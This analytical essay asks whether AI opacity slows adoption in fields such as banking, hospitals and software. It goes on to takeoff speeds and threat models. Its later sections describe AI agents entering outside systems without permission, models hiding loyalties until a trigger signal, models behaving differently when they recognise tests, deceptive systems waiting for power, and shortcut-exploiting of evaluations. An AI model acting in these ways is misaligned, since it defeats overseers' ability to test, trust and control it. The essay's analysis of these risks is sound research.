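The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, held workshops with 13 of them. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) states that ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of all the large banks that did so, and ten used it for fraud detection, about 26% of all the large banks that did so. These percentages imply that, of roughly 110 large banks, about 15 used AI for credit scoring and about 38 for fraud detection.

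*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks in the workshops mainly used decision trees for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mostly for fraud detection. Of the nine banks that answered a question about explaining their credit-scoring models, six called them fully explainable and three partially so, although the ECB found no common understanding of what "explainable" meant. Many banks kept their traditional models running beside the new ones, partly to be surer that they could explain the results.

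This is what we would expect if opacity slowed adoption. If opacity explains the whole difference, the adoption ratio is 15 to 38, or about 0.4. If adoption doubles every three years, that ratio implies a delay of about four years, which is much longer than the hospital evidence suggests but still not decades.

The true effect of opacity is probably smaller. EU law treats credit scoring as high-risk, while the banks expect most fraud detection to escape that category. Banks also had decades-old regression models that scored credit fairly well, so they had less to gain from replacing them. None of the 13 banks used generative AI for either job. For credit scoring, they cited development time and cost as well as trustworthiness, so opacity can explain at most part of their reluctance.

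Bank supervisors are setting conditions for complex models rather than banning them. The ECB has added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, according to Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework*.

Newer lenders have been less cautious. Conference slides published by GLC Europe describe traditional banks as relying on regression and scorecards and taking days or weeks to decide. Online lenders use ensembles and neural networks, often with limited or post hoc explanations, and decide within minutes. If these lenders win customers from the banks, opaque models can spread through lending even if no bank adopts them.

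### Recommender systems and software

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products people see online, adopted opaque models very quickly. Three Google engineers describe YouTube's system in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). Its models had about a billion learned parameters. Neural networks of this kind had become prominent only in 2012, when one won a major image-recognition contest, so they reached large-scale use within about four years.

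Google did not need to know why the network recommended a particular video. Its engineers made their final decisions by giving some viewers a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other viewers. With so many viewers, they could measure the effect of a change quickly, and a bad recommendation did the company almost no harm.

Wang and colleagues included recommender systems in their list of 47 uses, although such systems do not precisely fit their definition. The claim that organisations rarely use complex methods can only be true of the other uses on the list. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the models in recommender systems need other software around them, perhaps a million lines of code in total. This causes delay, but a more transparent model would need the surrounding code too.

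Software engineers now rely on language models, which are far more opaque than a recommender system from 2016. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising the AI model Claude. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully.

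An engineer can run a program that an AI model has rewritten and check whether it behaves like the original, without knowing why the model wrote a particular line. The engineer can also read the code, even though the model is opaque, and can find and change the faulty line if a test fails. Tests don't catch everything, so engineers may still be reluctant to trust AI with code where a rare fault could be disastrous.

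### Obstacles that businesses report

Official surveys suggest that many firms have more basic problems with AI than opacity. *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms* reports a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which the most common difficulties firms had in adopting or using AI were finding a use for it (39%), cost (21%) and lack of skills (16%). In a US Census Bureau survey analysed in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024), by far the most common reason firms gave for not planning to use AI was that it did not apply to their business.

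These surveys are old by the standards of AI, and they test the opacity argument only weakly, because a firm that sees no use for AI has not yet had to decide whether to trust an opaque system. Opacity could become a more common obstacle as firms find uses for AI and its cost falls.

The questionnaires may also obscure how much delay opacity explains. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI but do not use it to choose their reasons from a list. The list includes lack of expertise, unclear legal consequences, and worries about privacy and ethics, but it has no option for being unable to understand the system. A manager with that objection would have to choose something else. Adding that option would give forecasters better evidence.

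### When opacity matters most

A simple calculation helps explain why opacity matters more in some fields than in others. Suppose an AI system's output is right with probability *p*. Acting on a right output brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss *L*. Acting is worthwhile on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means:

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

The output has to be right more than half the time if the loss equals the benefit, and more than 99% of the time if the loss is 99 times the benefit. The user can apply the formula without understanding the system. Opacity matters when the user cannot estimate *p* well enough from the system's record, or cannot tell whether the record applies to the current case.

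**Slow feedback** makes *p* hard to estimate. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right, so a run that long is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. A large video site can collect 300 results almost at once, but a lender has to wait years to find out who repaid, and by then the economy or the applicants may have changed. A lender that can read the model can at least look for obvious mistakes in the meantime.

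**Harmful errors** raise the standard of proof. Showing by the same method that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 correct results in a row. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast companies could expand testing on real roads. Engineers would have needed much of that testing even if they had understood every decision the cars made, but better understanding might have shown them which situations to test first.

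**When nobody can check an output**, the user can judge it only by the system's track record. A radiologist can look at a flagged clot, and an engineer can run a program, so both can catch many errors before they do harm. A judge cannot check a prediction that a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, and if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody will ever know whether the prediction was right.

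The person who must answer for a decision faces a larger loss if it is wrong than the organisation does. A hospital may gain from a tool that is right 95% of the time, but a doctor who follows it in one of the other cases faces the patient's family and perhaps a lawsuit. The doctor therefore has more reason than the hospital's managers to want an explanation.

Life insurers can automate pricing even though they may wait decades to learn whether a prediction was right. The developer of Velogica, an automated system for pricing policies, says that people review fewer than 5% of applications, according to Wang and colleagues. Insurers can work this way because they don't need to be right about each customer. If they charge some people too much and others too little, the errors can largely cancel out across thousands of policies.

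For opacity to delay adoption, the harm from errors also has to fall on whoever chooses the system. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data, and left families with huge debts and no effective way to object. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned over it. But each error first harmed a family that had no say in whether to use the algorithm, so its opacity did little to stop the government from relying on it.

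The table applies the four conditions to the fields discussed above.

| Use | When the result is known | Cost of an error | Can somebody check first? | Who answers for an error | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending videos | Minutes | Almost nothing | Hardly necessary | Nobody in particular | Neural networks |
| Writing software | Minutes, if tests catch the fault | Usually small, occasionally severe | Yes, by running it | Engineer or firm | Language models |
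| Detecting fraud | Days or weeks | A stolen or wrongly blocked payment | Yes, by investigating | Bank | Decision trees, neural networks |
| Finding clots on scans | Days, sometimes never | Possibly a death | Yes, by looking | Radiologist | Neural networks |
| Scoring credit | Years | An unpaid loan or a wrongly refused one | No | Lender, who must give reasons | Regression, decision trees |
| Scoring defendants | Years, or never if detained | Needless jail or a new crime | No | Judge | Simple scores, some of them secret |

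The pattern fits the four conditions fairly well, but six fields are too few to separate the conditions' effects. In credit and criminal justice, complex models also seem to add little accuracy, which is reason enough to use simple ones. A better test would be a task where the result takes years, nobody can check the output, and a complex model is much more accurate than any simple one. If institutions still refused the complex model, they would be giving up a lot of accuracy because of opacity, and even the pessimistic ratio of 0.63 could be too optimistic.

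## What the evidence implies for takeoff speed

On the estimate above, opacity delays an AI tool's influence in hospitals by one to four years. Whether that slows takeoff depends on the kind of takeoff. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which is how quickly the best AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability, from "impact takeoff", which is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. Capabilities could take off long before impact if, for example, regulation and safety concerns kept very capable systems out of the economy for decades.

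Opacity directly affects the impact of AI models. A hospital that refuses to use an opaque model gets no benefit from it, but the model remains just as capable. Such refusals can slow capability growth only indirectly, by leaving developers with less revenue for research or less data from real use. Opacity could also slow capability growth if AI laboratories hesitated to use opaque models in their own research.

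Opacity probably slows takeoff only slightly by reducing developers' revenue. Suppose a quarter of a developer's potential sales are in fields like medicine, and opacity costs it 37% of those sales, which matches the loss of influence in the pessimistic case. Its total revenue is then about 9% lower. If revenue doubles every year, the developer reaches any given level of spending less than two months later than it otherwise would.

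The data lost when organisations keep AI out could matter more. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers have to learn from real use in each sector and sometimes in each organisation. If so, a hospital that keeps AI out also keeps it from getting better at hospital work. Scott Alexander disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He writes on behalf of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from its experience would not need decades on the road. But he doesn't show that AI will soon learn that efficiently.

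### Constant and growing delays

Suppose the capability of the best systems doubles every six months, and deployed systems trail them by a constant 24 months. Deployed systems are then always four doublings behind, so the best systems are 16 times as capable, but both improve at the same rate. The lag delays any transformation by two years but doesn't make it less abrupt.

Now suppose the delay starts at 24 months and grows by three months a year. In each year, deployed systems gain only nine months' worth of progress, so their capability doubles every eight months instead of every six. In general:

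deployed doubling time = capability doubling time / (1 − *g*)

Here *g* is how many years the delay grows each year, which is 0.25 in this example. If the delay instead shrinks by three months a year, *g* is −0.25 and deployed capability doubles every 4.8 months, faster than the capability of the best systems does. If *g* is 1, deployed capability never improves, because people keep using the same system.

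The table sets deployed capability at the start to 1.

| | Best systems | Deployed, constant delay | Deployed, growing delay | Deployed, shrinking delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 years | 256 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| After 4 years | 4,096 | 256 | 64 | 1,024 |

The absolute gap between the best AI systems and deployed ones widens whether the delay in deployment is constant or growing, so a constant delay is easy to mistake for a growing one. *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic (Favaro and Clark, 2026), reports that the best Claude model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that the newest model two years later could complete 12-hour tasks. A company that stayed exactly two years behind would then have been using AI whose longest tasks were about 1/180 as long as the newest model's, even though its delay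 had not grown.

The hospital estimate assumes that opacity removes a fixed share of a tool's influence, 7% in the middle case and 37% in the pessimistic one. A fixed share produces a constant delay, which postpones takeoff without slowing it. Three months is half the doubling time in this example, so for the delay to grow by three months a year, opacity would have to remove a further 29% of deployed capability every year. After two years it would have removed half, more than the 37% lost in the pessimistic case.

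### Which pattern fits hospitals

Epic's two sepsis models suggest a constant delay. Independent tests followed each version after roughly three years, although the second was far more complex.

Other evidence suggests that the delay is shrinking. Duke introduced Sepsis Watch about six years after neural networks became prominent. Chatbots based on language models reached the public in late 2022, and within about three years most surveyed hospitals used generative AI. The rate at which radiologists rejected the clot detector's findings also fell by more than half by the second year.

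Comparing Sepsis Watch with generative AI is not quite fair, because hospitals use generative AI largely for paperwork. For riskier uses, the delay may well be growing. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI devices by June 2026, and while that lasts, the delay for those uses grows by a year every year. The delay was growing in the same way at organisations still running Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, though neither delay is clearly due to opacity.

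Hospitals may also be giving AI the easiest jobs first. If they need one year to trust AI with notes and ten years to trust it with treatment decisions, their average delay will grow as they take on harder jobs, even if the delay for each job stays the same. The hospital record therefore supports the view that the delay from opacity stays constant or shrinks where somebody checks the AI's work. It provides little evidence about decisions an AI would make alone, because hospitals have hardly tried that.

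### The dispute over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow diffusion is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. These changes didn't require a better understanding of electric motors. So diffusion can take decades even without opacity, and even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how long AI will take to diffuse, opacity may explain only a few years of that time.

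They also warn against confusing access with use. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

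Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. To use a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software and train its staff, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which fits his own experience as a doctor near San Francisco. The two surveys presumably asked different questions of different doctors, and neither figure shows how often a chatbot changed a treatment. Alexander also writes that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, which seems inconsistent with the later tests of Epic's second version.

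Part of the disagreement is about whose adoption matters. The speed of economic change depends on the average adopter, so the caution of hospitals, banks and courts matters there. But *AI 2027* focuses mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. If laboratories can use AI to build much better AI, they may not need anybody else to adopt it first. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress will come from repeated feedback between research and real-world use.

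In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors. They agree that AI will be, broadly speaking, a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people but faster and cheaper. Before then, they expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as those industries become convinced that AI is reliable and build the workflows to use it. They agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

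The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce it by improving models alone. Their shared account of slow adoption mentions reliability, infrastructure and workflows, but not whether people can understand the systems. Opacity could still matter indirectly, because it makes reliability harder to establish. But the two sides would disagree about takeoff almost as much if every model were transparent.

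Some of their shared expectations already look cautious. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not work autonomously for long periods. Favaro and Clark report that by June 2026, the independent evaluator METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

### Where takeoff models put the delay

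Davidson's 2023 model forecasts AI capabilities by estimating how much computing power AI needs to match people, and how fast better chips, better algorithms and more spending will supply it. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. His measure therefore allows for some engineering, but not for delays at organisations, such as hospitals, that could adapt but choose not to.

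In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson put about a 50% chance on this capabilities takeoff lasting less than three years, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. But he expected deployment to take about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If capabilities take three years and deployment takes ten, the delay between them grows by seven years over a decade, or about 8.4 months a year. So a forecaster who expects capabilities to take off quickly can still expect the delay to grow steeply.

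Davidson gave three reasons for the slower deployment: new technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and organisations will try to block AI that would replace them, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions. Only the third resembles distrust of black boxes, and he expected some of that caution to persist despite strong evidence that AI was safe, because AI decisions would feel "creepy and weird" to many people. Davidson called his probabilities unstable, and the deployment figure is a judgment rather than an output of his model.

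In *GATE* (2025), a more recent model from the AI research group Epoch AI, investment buys computing power and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. GATE includes costs for expanding factories, data centres and other capital too quickly, so growth isn't instantaneous. But it doesn't model users deciding whether to trust an AI system. It also omits regulations that might protect occupations such as law, which the technical paper leaves to later versions.

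The default results show how much this omission can matter. Potlogea and Ho, two of the researchers behind GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. The model's default forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which they consider extremely unlikely. They also modeled three obstacles together: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot move to other jobs. With all three, growth at 40% automation was still 12% a year.

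GATE does not model slow adoption, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that critics have pointed this out. Because the model assumes quick adoption, the fast growth in its results is no evidence that adoption will be quick. Epoch AI itself recommends treating the results as a description of possible dynamics, not as precise predictions.

GATE shows how slow adoption could reduce AI capabilities as well as impact. If hospitals and firms leave AI unused, output grows less and there is less to reinvest. The effect is weaker when investors spend ahead of revenue, as they do in GATE, where an all-knowing planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Real investors spend far less, and if some wait for revenue before spending more, AI progress would be more sensitive to adoption.

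### Automating research inside the laboratory

An AI laboratory can avoid most of the delays described so far. It can use its own model in research without approval from an outside buyer or regulator, and its staff know the technology well. Much of its work is also software, where opacity matters least. Davidson therefore expected AI's impact on AI research to keep up fairly closely with AI capabilities, even if the rest of the economy lagged.

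Recent figures support him. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). By September, its share had passed 90%, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone's description of Anthropic's stock market prospectus in *别再盯着 800 亿美元亏损了* (2026).

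Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Counting code can exaggerate progress, because code is only part of research and a program eight times as long is not eight times as useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to present its technology as powerful.

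A better measure is how much of a research task AI can do alone. Leiphone reports that in August 2026, AI could do most of the work from a high-level goal, with people supervising the results, in about 26% of Anthropic's research and development tasks. In more than 90% of tasks, it could do at least large pieces of the work under guidance. It could do none of the measured tasks fully autonomously.

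Experiments at Anthropic show what AI can do when people define the problem well. In one test, Claude had to make a program for training AI run faster without changing its results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

Another experiment dealt with whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap that Anthropic had set as the target. Nine AI agents worked in parallel for a total of about 800 hours and closed 97%, at a cost of roughly $18,000. People had chosen both the question and the scoring method.

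### What still limits automated research

When AI automates part of research, the remaining work limits how much the whole speeds up. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating 26% of the work would therefore make research about 1.35 times as fast. In 2023, Davidson similarly guessed that AI research would go 1.3 times as fast with 20% of it automated and 1.8 times as fast with 40%.

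The 1.35 figure is only a rough guide to Anthropic's current speed. It leaves out the help AI gives with most other tasks, which would raise it, and the time people spend supervising AI, which would lower it. Also, 26% of tasks may not be 26% of the work. The formula is more useful for showing how much the work left to people limits the speedup. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but people did the other 10% at the old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast.

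Running experiments is one part that AI cannot easily speed up. Training a large model takes scarce chips, and the GATE paper notes that some computing steps must happen in sequence, so adding chips doesn't make them faster. Davidson also pointed out that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The same could happen with AI agents.

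Opacity makes results harder to check in AI laboratories too. AI research produces new models as well as ordinary code, and engineers can judge an opaque model only by testing it. Leiphone notes that a model may raise its score by exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of gaining the intended ability, much as antibiotic orders inflated the measured performance of Epic's first sepsis model. A laboratory can quickly design and run another test, while a hospital has to wait for patients. Opacity probably slows AI research somewhat, but there is little sign that it deters laboratories from using AI.

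Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would overturn their forecast, because the main limits on its power lie outside the laboratory and a better technical design cannot remove them. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Favaro and Clark say that no AI has yet designed and developed its own successor without people, and that this form of self-improvement is not inevitable.

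If research speeds up while outside institutions take as long as before to adopt new systems, more and more capability goes unused. Davidson thought laboratories might prefer to keep their best systems for research and deploy them only once further improvement had slowed. Very capable systems might also get past barriers quickly, for example by giving regulators good reasons to approve them. In the earlier example, if the constant delay of 24 months fell to zero, deployed systems would at once become 16 times as capable. Slow adoption in hospitals today is therefore weak evidence against an abrupt change later.

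## What the evidence implies for threat models

Reluctance to trust opaque AI can hinder a threat only if someone has to trust the system for the threat to occur. Some threat models require only a few people to trust it, and others require no one to.

| How AI gains power | Who has to trust it | Where opacity could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions hand it over | Thousands of organisations and their staff | Adoption, and letting AI act alone |
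| An AI company uses it internally | A few managers and reviewers | The review before staff start using it |
| It takes power without permission | Nobody, once it is running | Almost nowhere |
| A small group uses it to seize power | The group | The decision to depend on it |

### Power that institutions hand over

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control to AI systems they chose to adopt. In the first, institutions use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than safety, for example, so a police force's AI system may reduce the reports without making anyone safer. The figures look good for years, while people gradually lose the ability to see what is going wrong or correct it. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well because good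 behaviour gains them more of it. Society comes to depend on these systems, then a shock such as a war makes many of them fail at once, and people cannot recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without any AI system seeking power. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers. As AI takes over people's work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

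The hospital record applies most directly to these scenarios, because they need many organisations to adopt AI, act on its output and keep using it. On the estimate from hospitals, opacity would delay the harm by one to four years but not prevent it. Hospitals have also made a small-scale version of the mistake that begins Christiano's first scenario. They relied on Epic's sepsis model, which scored well on a measure that partly reflected doctors' own suspicions.

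The scenarios also depend on institutions letting AI act without a person's approval, which hospitals have rarely done. If opacity stops a gradual loss of control at any point, it is probably this one. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people will always be tempted to hand AI larger tasks from start to finish, but that doing so makes the work less legible and harder to control. They expect these risks to discourage people from ceding too much.

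### Whether competition overcomes reluctance

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down such caution, because organisations that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't. This can happen without anybody changing their mind. Suppose firms that refuse opaque AI have 90% of a market and firms that use it have 10%. If the sales of the firms using AI grow by a fraction *a* each year relative to the others' sales, they catch up after:

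years = ln(9) / ln(1 + *a*)

Catching up takes 45 years with a relative advantage of 5% a year, 12 years with 20%, and a little over five with 50%. Reluctance to use opaque AI can therefore last for decades where the AI is only slightly better, as in credit scoring, but not where it is much better. Hospitals may face less competitive pressure than most firms, since many patients have little choice of hospital, especially in an emergency.

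Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition favours recklessness. They note that Waymo, the self-driving car developer with the best safety results, was pulling ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, this market rewarded safety rather than transparency, and Waymo's cars rely on neural networks too.

They concede that competition worked badly in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product. A gradual loss of human influence would be at least as hard to trace. They also think that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because either the person approves decisions without scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins the business. Their account therefore partly supports the view that competition can overcome reluctance, although they expect auditing, monitoring and regulation to keep people in control.

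### Use inside AI companies

An AI developer can give its own model a lot of influence after persuading very few people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

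| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. Classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI sees a major change in risk when its staff start using a model, because the model can then directly affect the company's own systems.

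Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a small number of people decide on safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends them, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These reviewers do sometimes object. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models.

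OpenAI's experience also supports the argument about unforeseen conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a model by staff for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

But the delays have been short. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI paused part of one model's training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone during research, so it keeps models in sealed environments, monitors them, and can stop their output within 35 seconds. Duke's hospital still used a sepsis model that was uninterpretable, but tested it harder and assigned a nurse to it.

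The delays could grow if companies demand more proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. If a company refused to continue training without a full safety case, opacity would slow it considerably.

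Anthropic's staff were using an advanced model heavily before the public had heard of it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), employees were using the unreleased Model 2 to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) treats use by customers as a less likely source of catastrophic harm than use inside the company, at least for misalignment that is already known or that appears only in some contexts.

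In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. That reason will stop applying as models improve. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Anthropic's staff were therefore relying on a model that, in the view of well-informed outsiders, nobody had shown to be aligned. This suggests that opacity deters AI companies even less than it deters hospitals, although the review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report.

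Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to object. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, while Anthropic's staff can use the models whether or not outsiders are convinced.

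Competition matters inside these companies too. Amodei has called for slower progress in AI capabilities, yet *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reprints Amodei's explanation that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if its own technology is among the most advanced. It also lists complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that one of Anthropic's safety frameworks has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

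Outside assessors may mean that a company has to convince more people. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company, including METR and the interpretability specialist Goodfire. If the assessors' objections can delay staff use of a model, opacity will matter more at this step than it has so far.

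### Power taken without permission

An AI system that breaks into computers, copies itself or steals money doesn't need anybody to adopt it, so a hospital that has refused to buy any AI can still be a victim. Agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic have already entered outside organisations' systems without permission, in incidents disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of these incidents.

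Slow adoption offers some indirect protection. A hostile system can do more damage where AI already runs factories, power grids or hospital equipment, because it has more machinery to take over and fewer people can intervene. But reluctance to use opaque systems probably keeps automation out of those places for only a few extra years.

Reluctance to use opaque AI could also make an attack easier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against a misaligned system are the ones that protect against human attackers, such as secure software and well-guarded infrastructure. They point out that AI can strengthen these defences by finding software faults before an attacker does. If a hospital's security team refuses to use AI because it is opaque, the refusal slows the hospital's defence but not the attacking system.

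### Power for a small group

People might also use AI to take power for themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone attempting a coup has always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI can do their work, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company may no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that openly obey one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and a small group having sole access to far more capable AI.

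Opacity ought to discourage such a group. The group needs AI that works the first time and stays loyal, and it has little opportunity to test either without being discovered. A system might refuse an illegal order at the decisive moment, or turn out to be secretly loyal to someone else. By the earlier formula for when to act on an AI system's output, a plotter who considers failure nine times as bad as success is good needs more than a 90% chance of success before acting.

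However, human accomplices are opaque too. A general can promise support and then betray the plot, yet people still attempt coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and only about half succeeded. An AI system would not have to be very dependable to compare well with human accomplices. The leaders of an AI company could also run thousands of private simulations of a crisis and retrain any model that disobeyed. These tests would not be conclusive, because a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently in a real crisis.

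Opacity may help plotters who plant a hidden loyalty in a model more than it deters them. If auditors could read a model's loyalties directly, they could find a hidden one before the model reached a ministry or an army. As long as auditors can only test behaviour, developers can train the model to behave normally until it receives a particular signal. Only the people who planted the loyalty would know which signal to test for.

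Opacity would probably deter an insider who trained the model less than an outsider who has to trust somebody else's. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption does not settle the matter, because their analysis excludes military AI.

### Whether early tests would catch a misaligned system

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, astronomers once gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle it.

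In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the usual story in which an AI system takes an instruction too literally and seizes the world's resources to carry it out. They think organisations adopt a technology for serious work only after it has behaved well in less serious work. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would therefore be shut down and redesigned long before anyone gave it important decisions.

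A more worrying possibility is a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. Developers already test for deception, better AI makes deception easier to detect, and defenders can examine a system's internals. They acknowledge that how much defenders can learn from those internals depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in interpretability.

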